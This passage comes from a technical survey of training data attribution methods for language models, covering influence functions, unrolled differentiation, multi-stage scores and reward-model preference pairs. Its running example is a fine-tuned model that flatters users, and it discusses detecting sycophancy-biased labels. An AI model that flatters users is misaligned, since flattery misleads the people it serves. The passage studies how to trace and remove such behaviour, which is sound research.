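Kreer and colleagues draw the samples by starting at the trained parameters and repeatedly taking a small gradient step, pulling the parameters back towards the start and adding random noise. After each update they record the loss on every training example and query. This avoids computing a separate gradient for each training example, but requires running the model on all of them at every draw.

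A language model computes its loss token by token, so the same samples yield scores for pairs of tokens, $-\text{Cov}(\ell_{i,s},\ell_{j,s'})$. These scores concern the prediction of particular tokens, whereas the position scores from the gradient formula mix in the losses of later tokens. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the strongest relationships linked words with their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and numerals with their spellings, such as "3" and "three". To show these relationships, Kreer and colleagues used correlations instead of covariances, which discards the size of the effect much as cosine similarity does. They didn't check the token scores by retraining.

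The retraining results depend on the kind of model. On a small image classifier, the Bayesian scores matched EK-FAC and did slightly better when the dataset was small. The fine-tuning test used a 14-million-parameter language model and 4,096 Wikipedia sequences, with 100 models retrained on random halves of the data.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
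| Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The Bayesian figure is the best from a wide search over sampling settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close it. They may be right, but their only fine-tuning evidence so far favours the methods they want to replace. That evidence also shows little gain from curvature, since EK-FAC's lead over gradient similarity is small compared with the spread.

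Sampling can save time when there are few queries. On 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for the largest models, mainly because EK-FAC first has to estimate its factors. With many queries, EK-FAC can reuse those factors for all of them. The comparison measured only time and memory, so it doesn't show that sampling's scores were as accurate as EK-FAC's.

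### Working backwards from the query

The bidirectional method of Berdoz and colleagues, which moves the model towards a generated text and away from it, may look unrelated to influence functions. To first order it computes nearly the same quantity. Let $\theta_-$ be the parameters after steps that make the query text $q$ more likely and $\theta_+$ those after steps that make it less likely. Each step multiplies the gradient by an inverse Fisher estimate $F^{-1}$, so for a training passage $z$ and some constant $c$,

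$$L(z,\theta_-)-L(z,\theta_+)\approx-2c\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}F^{-1}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta).$$

Because $F$ is symmetric, the query's effect on the passage equals the passage's effect on the query. The right-hand side is a constant times the influence score of the passage on the query's loss. Berdoz and colleagues discard its sign, but under this approximation, keeping the sign would separate passages that promote the text from those that suppress it.

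The method therefore avoids the full inverse but still approximates the curvature with a diagonal Fisher estimate, which scales each parameter separately and ignores interactions between parameters. The estimate uses real labels but squares each token's gradient before summing, so it has no cross-terms between tokens. The method's main advantage is that scoring a passage requires only the passage's loss under two models and no gradient.

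Besides the small retraining test, Berdoz and colleagues ran a quicker check, taking one gradient step on the top-ranked passages and measuring how much the probability of the query text changed, in either direction. For a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, a step on the method's top three passages changed the probability by 101% on average, compared with 91% for passages chosen by BM25, a standard word-matching search method, and 4% for random passages. With only the top passage, BM25 produced a larger change than the method, 159% against 134%. For literary style, a step on the method's top 20 passages changed the probability by 471%, compared with 259% for the best alternative.

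This check measures the effect of one more training step, which depends mainly on gradient similarity. A method could do well on it but predict retraining poorly, for the same reason that A outranked B without curvature. The tests also used only small models trained from scratch. Each query needs two passes over the training data, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for the largest pretraining corpora. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand conversations would be far less demanding, but they didn't test one.

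### Storing gradients for later queries

Methods that do use training gradients must recompute them for every new set of queries or store them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. TrackStar, which stores compressed gradients for a whole pretraining corpus, needs up to 87 terabytes, according to Kreer and colleagues.

Heo and colleagues compress gradients further by using EK-FAC to choose which directions to keep. They apply half of the curvature correction (the inverse square root) to the training gradient and project it onto a smaller set of directions. They then store only the sign of each number, plus one scale for each layer. They correct and project the query gradient in the same way but keep its full values. For a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters, this reduced the storage for one example from 62.4 gigabytes to about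 116 kilobytes.

On GPT-2, 96 kilobytes per example gave a higher LDS than any rival compression method achieved with 1,536 kilobytes. Retraining the fine-tuned models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, would have taken too much computation, so Heo and colleagues instead measured how closely the compressed scores reproduced the EK-FAC ranking. On GPT-2, agreement with EK-FAC near the top of the ranking correlated with LDS at 0.95 across methods and storage sizes, but no one has checked whether this holds for the larger fine-tuned models.

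## Fine-tuning that stops early and comes in stages

Fine-tuning often stops after only a few passes over the data (epochs), before the gradient of the training loss reaches zero. The influence formula can still be computed at that point, and in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) worked out what the result estimates.

### The question the score answers

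Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, $s_i(\theta)$ the model's logits on training example $i$, and $L_i$ the loss on that example as a function of the logits. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(s_i(\theta),s_i(\theta_s)\big)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2.$$

The first term takes the place of the training loss. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the height of the loss above its tangent at the old logits:

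$$D_i(s,s')=L_i(s)-L_i(s')-\nabla L_i(s')\cdot(s-s').$$

For the next-token loss, the actual next token cancels out of this expression, leaving the KL divergence from the stopped model's predictions to the new ones, summed over positions. The first term therefore penalises any change in the predictions on the training data, whether or not those predictions were right. The second term gives example $z$ its extra weight. The third penalises movement of the parameters, with strength set by the damping constant $\lambda$.

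When $\epsilon=0$, the other two terms are zero at $\theta_s$ and can't go lower, so $\theta_s$ is an optimum however early the run stopped. The second derivatives of the first term at that point are exactly the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, because the divergence has zero slope there and the curvature of the logits drops out. The derivation from the classical case then goes through:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

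*Steering by Influence* points out that the damped Gauss–Newton score is therefore an exact influence on this objective, even though it only approximates the classical influence.

For the flattering model, the score estimates how much flattery would change if someone adjusted the finished model slightly to fit one conversation better while keeping its other predictions and its parameters roughly the same. Leave-one-out retraining tests whether the model would have flattered if that conversation had never been in the data. Bae, Ng and colleagues divided the gap between the score and retraining into five parts. They measured each part as the average distance between two models' outputs on the training data. The sizes below come from a two-layer transformer trained for 10 epochs on newspaper text.

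| Part | What it changes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining begins at the finished parameters, not at the original starting point | 57.9 |
| Proximity | A penalty keeps the parameters near their finished values | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence | The divergence replaces the training loss, which removes the effect of simply training for longer | 61.7 |
| Linearisation | A first-order estimate replaces the actual minimum | 5.0 |
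| Solver | An iterative method approximates the inverse | 3.3 |

Warm start, proximity and non-convergence make the PBRF differ from retraining, while linearisation and the solver introduce errors in estimating the PBRF. Most of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining comes from the first three. On five networks that classified handwritten digits, the scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF but only −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch. Each comparison used just 20 deleted examples, and the retrained networks ran for 1.5 times as many epochs as the originals, so some of the disagreement with retraining may reflect the extra training.

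Bae, Ng and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and they are probably right. It is less suited to explaining how a behaviour arose, because slightly changing the finished model may reveal little about how an example affected it earlier in training.

### What the last checkpoint hides

Suppose a model's only parameter is the log-odds of one token, and its only training example has that token as the correct answer. The measurement is also the log-odds. When the token has probability $p$, the loss has a gradient of size $1-p$ and a curvature of $p(1-p)$.

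| Probability | Gradient size | Curvature | Score, no damping | Score, damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 10.0 | 4.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1.01 | 0.09 |

Training that raises the token's probability from 0.10 to 0.99 increases its log-odds by 6.8, all due to the one example. But at the final checkpoint the example's gradient is a ninetieth of what it was at the start, so gradient similarity makes the example look almost irrelevant. Dividing by the curvature recovers part of the effect, because the curvature has shrunk too, but even modest damping removes most of what was recovered.

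The final parameters also don't record when the model trained on each example. Later steps can undo what the model learned from an early example, but no steps follow the last batch. If the learning rate falls towards zero during the run, a gradient near the beginning moves the parameters further than an identical gradient near the end. With Adam, two equal gradients can also produce very different updates, because each update depends on running averages that the final weights don't include.

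### Following a change through training

Unrolled differentiation accounts for all of this by differentiating through the training steps themselves. Suppose that each step uses a batch of $B$ examples, and multiply the loss on $z$ by $1+\epsilon$ wherever it occurs, so that $\epsilon=-1$ removes it. If $g_k$ is the gradient of $z$ at step $k$ and $H_j$ the curvature of the batch at step $j$, the chain rule gives

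$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon}=-\sum_{k:\,z\in\text{batch }k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,g_k.$$

Each use of the example pushes the parameters by $-\eta_kg_k/B$, and every later step multiplies that push by $I-\eta H$. With a learning rate of 0.01, a push along a direction with curvature 8 shrinks to 92% of its size at each step, so only 0.02% remains after 100 steps. Along a direction with curvature 0.5, 61% remains after 100 steps. Early examples therefore affect the final parameters mostly along directions with low curvature.

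This calculation doesn't need the model to converge (*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, 2025), but its plain form requires storing the parameters from every step. The largest model to which anyone had applied it exactly had 300,000 parameters, according to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

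TracIn's sum over checkpoints is a cheaper way to include early gradients, but it ignores what later steps do to each push.

SOURCE, the method that Bae, Lin and colleagues propose, keeps an approximation of those later effects. It cuts the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Over a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the multiplier for a direction with curvature $h$ is

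$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta Kh}}{h}.$$

In steep directions this is close to $1/h$, as in the influence formula. In flat directions it approaches $\eta K$, because a short run can't move the parameters any further. The expression behaves much like $1/(h+\lambda)$ with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, which is a reason to choose that value as the damping constant and to use more damping for shorter runs.

The two-parameter example from the discussion of curvature shows how this affects a ranking. Example A had a gradient of size 4 in a direction with curvature 8, and example B had a gradient of size 1 in a direction with curvature 0.5.

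| $\eta K$ | A, SOURCE | B, SOURCE | Matching damping | A, damped | B, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 1.67 |

A has more influence than B after a very short run, but less after a longer one. An undamped influence function would rank B above A regardless of the run's length.

For a run with several segments, SOURCE multiplies each segment's contribution by $e^{-\eta Kh}$ for each later segment. The Adam version also includes the optimizer's scaling of each parameter, which it holds constant within a segment. This amounts to using less damping for parameters on which Adam takes larger steps.

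Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. The results below are for a small clothing-image classifier trained for 20 epochs. Compute is relative to EK-FAC influence functions at one checkpoint, and the last column averages scores over ten separately trained models.

| Method | Cost | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
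| TracIn | Six sets of gradients, no curvature | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaging parameters within segments | 3 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 6 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

SOURCE applied to a single model did about as well here as influence functions averaged over ten models. It also had the highest LDS among the single-model methods on the other tasks, which included fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

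The test most relevant to fine-tuning stopped training after three epochs, on two datasets in which 30% of the labels or target values were wrong. This time influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. But the damping probably put influence functions at a disadvantage. They used $10^{-8}$, while SOURCE's own rule gives roughly 0.04 for the three-epoch image run. Some of SOURCE's lead may therefore come from more suitable damping, which influence functions could use with no extra compute.

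### Exact differentiation

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the approximation and compute the derivative through the whole training run. They treat the weights of all training examples as one vector $w$, with every entry equal to 1 in the original run, and the measurement after training as a function $f(w)$. An algorithm called REPLAY computes the exact gradient $\nabla_wf$ by working backwards through the steps, including the optimizer's internal state. The prediction for a changed dataset is then

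$$f(w)\approx f(\mathbf 1)+\nabla_wf(\mathbf 1)\cdot(w-\mathbf 1).$$

One test of MAGIC involved fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on instruction data and removing random sets of 1% of the examples. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the losses after retraining, while existing methods did no better than chance. On an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for existing methods. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close in size to the actual losses.

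This suggests that a first-order estimate can work very well for a fine-tuned language model, and that much of the error comes from the shortcuts used to compute it. However, the result covers only small random removals.

The test also fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, which is unusual. Retraining normally varies both, so part of the outcome is random and no attribution method can predict that part. With both fixed, all the variation comes from the data. This setting suits someone studying one particular model, but it is harder for methods that estimate how an average training run would respond. The 0.97 is therefore not directly comparable with an LDS averaged over random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds would extend them to the usual setting.

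MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the example weights changes the gradient $\nabla_wf$ only slightly. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, but modified versions often are. The calculation must follow the original run, so a finished checkpoint isn't enough. One backward pass through the run scores every training example for one measurement, and each further measurement needs another pass. This makes MAGIC better suited to a few important questions about a planned fine-tuning run than to routine searches on an existing model.

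### Subtracting the base model

Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA) is a simpler correction. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, start from gradient similarity and make two changes. They average the score over checkpoints from all $N$ epochs, then subtract the score from the base model, before fine-tuning:

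$$\text{DDA}(z)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}S(z,\theta_i)-\beta\,S(z,\theta_0).$$

Here $S$ is the similarity score at a given checkpoint and $\beta$ sets the strength of the subtraction, which is meant to remove similarity already present in the base model. If a training summary and a query resemble each other only because both are about England, their gradients may match even before fine-tuning. The full method also contrasts correct outputs with wrong ones, as Ladhak and colleagues do.

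Wu and colleagues reused Ladhak and colleagues' idea of planting wrong names in news summaries. They fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters each and measured the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random planted error above a random clean example. DDA scored between 0.82 and 0.94 across twelve combinations of model and error. The word-matching method BM25 averaged 0.74 and scored higher than the three competing gradient-based methods in every combination. In one of the Llama 2 tests, removing the averaging lowered DDA's AUC from 0.93 to 0.85, and removing the subtraction lowered it to 0.68.

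DDA uses no curvature. With ten epochs, it needs gradients at eleven checkpoints, plus any further fine-tuning for the contrast. Its accuracy on planted errors is weak evidence that it can predict the effects of retraining, and there is reason to expect it to do so poorly. Suppose the query in the one-token example asks for the same token as the training example. The product of the two gradients is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ before training and 0.0001 at the end. TracIn counts the early product as a large contribution, but DDA with $\beta=1$ subtracts it, so the example that taught the model the token gets a negative score. The subtraction may help to detect unusual data, but it doesn't follow from the counterfactual that influence functions are meant to estimate.

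### Behaviour that comes from pretraining

The flattery may not come from the fine-tuning conversations at all. The model could have learned it in pretraining, in which case we need to know how a change in the pretraining data would carry through to the fine-tuned model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, derive a score for this by linking the two stages with a penalty. They assume that the fine-tuned parameters $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ minimise

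$$L_{\text{ft}}(\theta)+\frac\alpha2\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{pt}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_{\text{pt}}$ are the pretrained parameters. Giving a pretraining passage $z$ more weight shifts $\theta_{\text{pt}}$ as in the ordinary influence formula. The penalty then pulls $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ along by $\alpha(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}$ times that shift. With the sign convention used so far, the score is

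$$\mathcal I_f(z)=-\alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^{\top}(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta_{\text{pt}}).$$

In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, a fraction $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$ of the pretraining shift remains after fine-tuning. All of the shift remains if $h$ is zero, and only 1% remains if $h$ is 99 times $\alpha$. Fine-tuning therefore removes more of pretraining's influence in directions that the fine-tuning data constrain more.

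The weak point is the penalty, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include one. To support it, Bao and colleagues show that fine-tuning moved the weights of two models by at most 8% of their original norm. But a short run with a small learning rate would also end near its starting point, even without a penalty. The formula requires the remaining gradient of the fine-tuning loss to exactly cancel the gradient of the penalty, and a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee that.

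SOURCE links the stages without an artificial penalty. It estimates that a fraction $e^{-\eta Kh}$ of the shift survives fine-tuning in a direction with curvature $h$. If we set $\alpha=1/(\eta K)$, this formula and the penalty formula agree in flat directions but differ greatly in high-curvature ones. At $h=10\alpha$, 9% of the shift survives under the penalty formula and only 0.005% under SOURCE.

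The multi-stage score needs EK-FAC factors for both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. In each model, the factors take about three times as much space as the weights in attention layers and 5.25 times as much in feed-forward layers. To avoid computing a gradient for every pretraining passage, Bao and colleagues first select passages close in meaning to the query. This is sensible for tracing facts, but it could miss the sources of a habit such as flattery, because the model may have learned that tone from texts about unrelated subjects.

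They tested the score on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model, by asking it factual questions and checking whether sentences stating the facts ranked near the top. With little damping, the multi-stage score beat both BM25 and a single-stage influence function, which used only the fine-tuned model. With damping of $10^{-4}$, its advantage over the single-stage score and gradient similarity was small. Even the best results were far from perfect, and the test involved no retraining. In a case study, a larger model wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The top-ranked Wikipedia article says that they are not a Chinese tradition and describes a similar cookie from Kyoto, so it is on the right subject but can't easily explain the mistake.

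The retraining evidence for SOURCE's attribution across stages comes only from image classifiers. In one experiment, Bae, Lin and colleagues trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. SOURCE was better than influence functions at predicting how removing first-stage images would affect the final model's predictions on the 30-degree digits. Influence functions had to treat the two stages as a single dataset.

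## Pairwise preference losses and reward models

A language model can also learn flattery from people's comparisons of its responses. If labelers tend to choose the more flattering of two replies, a reward model trained on their choices will reward flattery, and a language model trained to earn high reward will learn to flatter. Finding the comparisons responsible requires influence scores for preference pairs. These scores usually estimate each pair's effect on the reward model's loss on a validation set of other pairs. That loss is differentiable and doesn't require sampling text.

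### The gradient of a pair

The loss on a pair depends on the parameters only through the margin, $m=r_\theta(x,y^{+})-r_\theta(x,y^{-})$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L=-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m,\qquad \nabla m=\nabla r_\theta(x,y^{+})-\nabla r_\theta(x,y^{-}).$$

The contrastive measurement that Dai and colleagues used for grammar has the same form, but here it is the training gradient. Putting it into the influence formula gives

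$$\mathcal I_f(z)=\sigma(-m)\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla m.$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the model assigns to the labeler preferring the other response. It approaches zero as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, so well-fitted pairs drop down the influence ranking. The rest of the formula estimates how a parameter change that widens the margin would affect the measurement.

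Suppose a reward model has two parameters, one that multiplies a reply's flattery score and one that multiplies its accuracy score. The chosen reply has flattery 3 and accuracy 2, and the rejected one has flattery 1 and accuracy 2. Then $\nabla m=(2,0)$, so training on this pair changes only the flattery parameter, even though both replies are accurate. If both replies had flattery 3 and differed only in accuracy, training would leave the flattery parameter unchanged. SFT on either reply, by contrast, would make the whole reply more likely.

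The score therefore applies to the comparison as a whole. If we split it by response, neither part would correspond to a possible change in the data, because the loss isn't defined for a single response. The parts would also include quantities that training leaves undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, so the gradient of any shift common to both rewards would appear in both parts and cancel only when we combine them. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) finds the same dependence on a difference of gradients for DPO.

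In a neural network, the prompt's contributions to the two responses' reward gradients cancel only partly. Each layer receives the same inputs at the prompt's positions for both responses. But the model usually computes the reward at the last token, and the derivatives that flow back to the prompt differ because the responses differ. Two pairs about the same subject can therefore have similar gradients just because they share that subject.

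### Removing a pair or swapping its label

If a labeler made a mistake, we can remove the pair or swap its label. Swapping turns the margin into $-m$ and the gradient into $\sigma(m)\nabla m$. The change from the original gradient is

$$\sigma(m)\nabla m-\big(-\sigma(-m)\nabla m\big)=\big[\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)\big]\nabla m=\nabla m,$$

whatever the margin. Removing the pair changes the gradient by only $\sigma(-m)\nabla m$.

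| Margin | Weight of removal, $\sigma(-m)$ | Weight of swapping | Curvature weight, $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 1 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 |

At a margin of $m = 4$, swapping a pair has about 56 times the weight of removing it. If the label is wrong, the model has already fit the wrong label, and the pair looks harmless when judged by its removal score. Computing the swap score as well takes almost no extra computation, because it is the removal score divided by $\sigma(-m)$, and finding $m$ requires only the two rewards.

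A low removal score can still be right, since deleting one of many pairs with the same mistake changes little, as with duplicated examples. But the score can also be low because we calculate it after training, when the pair's weight has shrunk from its initial value of about 0.5. The inverse curvature could compensate for the smaller weight, but damping tends to prevent this, as in the earlier single-token example.

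The swap score is only a first-order estimate, and replacing a label is a large change. As the margin falls from 4 towards 0, the pair's curvature weight rises from 0.018 to 0.25, which slows the model's movement. The score will therefore tend to exaggerate the effect of a swap, so it is safer for ranking pairs than for predicting how far the model would move.

Experiments on classifiers fit this account. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and ranked the emails by each one's estimated influence on its own loss. For a logistic regression, checking emails in this order repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest loss first. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) tested the same kind of score on an image network trained for 100 epochs, where finding 80% of the wrong labels required inspecting 75% of the images. According to the paper, the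 score in effect measures the size of each image's gradient. A network that has memorised an image's wrong label will have a small gradient for that image, which may be why the ranking failed. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) directly estimates the effect of changing labels, in order to find a small set of training labels that would reverse a classifier's prediction if changed.

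For SFT, the closest equivalent of swapping is rewriting the response, as Luo and colleagues did in their abstention experiments. Rewriting also replaces the example's gradient instead of scaling it. Reweighting the original examples produced no consistent pattern, but rewriting moved the abstention rate in either direction, depending on whether the new responses declined or answered.

The larger effect of a swap also makes mistakes more harmful. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Most of these methods identify suspect pairs, then remove or swap them. In their main tests, they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on four datasets and graded its responses with a separate reward model. One method flags a pair when most of six public reward models score the rejected response higher. Removing these pairs gave a higher average grade than swapping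 them on all four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal raised the average from 6.3 to 8.5, while swapping lowered it to 3.2. Some of the flagged labels were probably correct, or the responses were too similar for either label to be reliable. It is therefore better to inspect a label with a high swap score than to reverse it automatically.

When neither response is better, the pair can count as a tie, with a loss that averages over both possible labels. Its gradient is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)\nabla m$, which is zero when the margin $m$ is zero and grows with the margin's absolute value, whereas the gradient for a correctly labelled pair shrinks as its margin grows. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this result for DPO in *Selective Tie Learning*. They add pairs of equally good responses that differ in some irrelevant feature, so that the model stops relying on that feature. Under simplifying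 assumptions, they prove that if only the margins are known, the best ties to choose are those with the largest absolute margins. In experiments that included large language models, their selected ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as larger random sets of ties.

### Curvature from comparisons

Differentiating the loss a second time gives

$$\nabla^2L=\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^{\top}-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla^2m.$$

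Gauss–Newton keeps the part with $\nabla m\,\nabla m^{\top}$, which has rank one, meaning that it has curvature in only one direction, and that curvature is never negative. The part with $\nabla^2m$ can have negative eigenvalues. It would be zero if training changed only the final layer, because the reward is linear in that layer's weights, but LoRA changes matrices throughout the network.

Both weights shrink as the margin grows. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) derives this effect for DPO. The weight on the dropped part is always larger than the weight on the part Gauss–Newton keeps, by a factor of $1/\sigma(m)$, so a close fit doesn't make Gauss–Newton more accurate in relative terms. As with next-token models, the dropped parts would average out if the predicted probabilities matched the labels, but a reward model trained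 on the same pairs for several epochs may be overconfident.

The Gauss–Newton matrix is easier to compute for preference pairs than for next-token models, where estimating it usually involves sampling labels. A pair's exact contribution is the outer product of $\sqrt{\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)}\,\nabla m$ with itself, which requires only the gradient of the margin $m$. Using the gradient of the loss with the real label, as DataInf does, weights the outer product of $\nabla m$ with itself by $\sigma(-m)^2$ instead of $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$. The correct weight is $e^m$ times this one, so the curvature is about 55 times too small at a margin of 4 and about 7 times too large at a margin of −2.

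The Gauss–Newton matrix for 5,000 pairs is a sum of 5,000 rank-one terms, so it can have curvature in at most 5,000 directions. For a reward model with 42 million LoRA parameters, that leaves about 41,995,000 directions in which the damped inverse is $1/\lambda$. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 responses would give curvature in far more directions, because every token position contributes its own term, and each term can have curvature in thousands of directions.

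With the exact Gauss–Newton matrix, the leftover directions don't affect the scores of the training pairs, because every training gradient is a multiple of some $\nabla m$ and lies within the 5,000 directions. They matter when we score a candidate pair for the dataset. Damping can also outweigh the curvature within the 5,000 directions. If the vectors $\nabla m$ are perpendicular and have length 1, a pair with a margin of 0 contributes a curvature of $0.25/5{,}000=0.00005$ in its own direction, and a damping constant of 0.01 is 200 times as large. If instead all the pairs have a margin of 0 and each $\nabla m$ has a tenth of its squared length along one shared direction, the curvature there is 0.025, which exceeds the damping. In practice, curvature therefore mainly reduces the weight of directions that many pairs share, such as a preference for long responses.

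Pairs also strain the assumptions behind K-FAC. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two versions by the number of loss terms. K-FAC-expand suits next-token training, where each position has its own loss, and treats the positions much like separate examples. K-FAC-reduce suits networks that combine the positions before computing a single loss, as a reward model does, and merges a sequence's positions before building the two factors. Each version is exact for deep linear networks in its own setting, but researchers have generally used the expand version for transformers. Eschenhagen and colleagues found little difference between the two when training a vision transformer and a graph network, though they tested training speed, not influence scores. According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026),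 the reduce version takes less computation.

Neither version automatically accounts for the minus sign in $\nabla m$. Suppose the reward gradient for a single parameter is 3 for both responses. Then $\nabla m=0$, and the pair has no Gauss–Newton curvature for that parameter. Treating the responses as two separate sequences gives $3^2+3^2=18$, before multiplying by the pair's weight, because it omits the cross-terms that would cancel the squares. EK-FAC can correct the curvature along its chosen directions only if it measures that curvature with the gradient of the whole pair.

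### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores can find biased labels in preference data. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model with rank-16 LoRA for four epochs on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations in which people chose the more helpful of two replies. Before training, they planted one of two biases:

- For length bias, they took a random fifth of the pairs and swapped the label wherever the labeler had chosen the shorter response. This changed 6.56% of all labels.
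- For sycophancy bias, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how much each response flattered or agreed with the user. They then swapped some labels to favour the more sycophantic response, which changed 4.17%.

The measurement was the loss on a validation set chosen to oppose the bias. The length set contained 2,629 pairs in which the better response was also shorter, and the sycophancy set contained 171 pairs in which the better response was less sycophantic. Training pairs with high scores are therefore suspect.

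They used DataInf to approximate the curvature and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes by randomly permuting its entries, flipping random signs and summing the entries in bins. Compression hardly changed accuracy and cut the time for 100,000 pairs from 28.8 hours to 11.1 hours, plus about 90 seconds to compute the scores.

The table shows the AUC for each bias, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence uses only the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled choice, and entropy uses the model's uncertainty about that choice. The two distance methods compare the model's internal activations on training and validation pairs.

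| Method | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 |

Influence scores also detected more planted errors than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same false alarm rate. Both chatbots saw a few examples and then chose which response was more helpful. The weak result for confidence, which depends only on the margin, is consistent with a model that has fit many of the wrong labels. The influence score includes the same fading factor but also depends on the direction of $\nabla m$, which evidently provided most of the information.

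An AUC of 0.80 still leaves many false alarms to check. Catching 80% of the planted length errors also means flagging 34% of the other pairs. The flagged pairs then include about 790 real errors and 4,700 false alarms, so roughly one in seven has a swapped label. For sycophancy, it is about one in sixteen.

Min and colleagues also scored the original dataset, which had no planted errors. Four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, judged the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random pairs without seeing the original labels.

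| Pairs | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, most suspect | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This result is more convincing because the labelers made the mistakes themselves and the annotators judged helpfulness, not length or flattery. It also shows how noisy the data are, since annotators disagreed with a third of the random labels in the sycophancy experiment.

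The validation set largely determines what the method finds. When Min and colleagues replaced the set of short winners with one of long winners, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost as far below chance as it had been above. The score apparently measured agreement with the validation set's length preference much more than response quality. Any influence-based search for bad data carries this risk because it uses the validation set as the standard of quality, as *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* points out.

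The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses length alone. Every planted error made the longer response the winner, so flagging every pair with a longer winner would catch all the errors. Judging from the proportions in the data, this rule would have an AUC of about 0.64 to 0.70, higher than all the baselines in the table but lower than influence.

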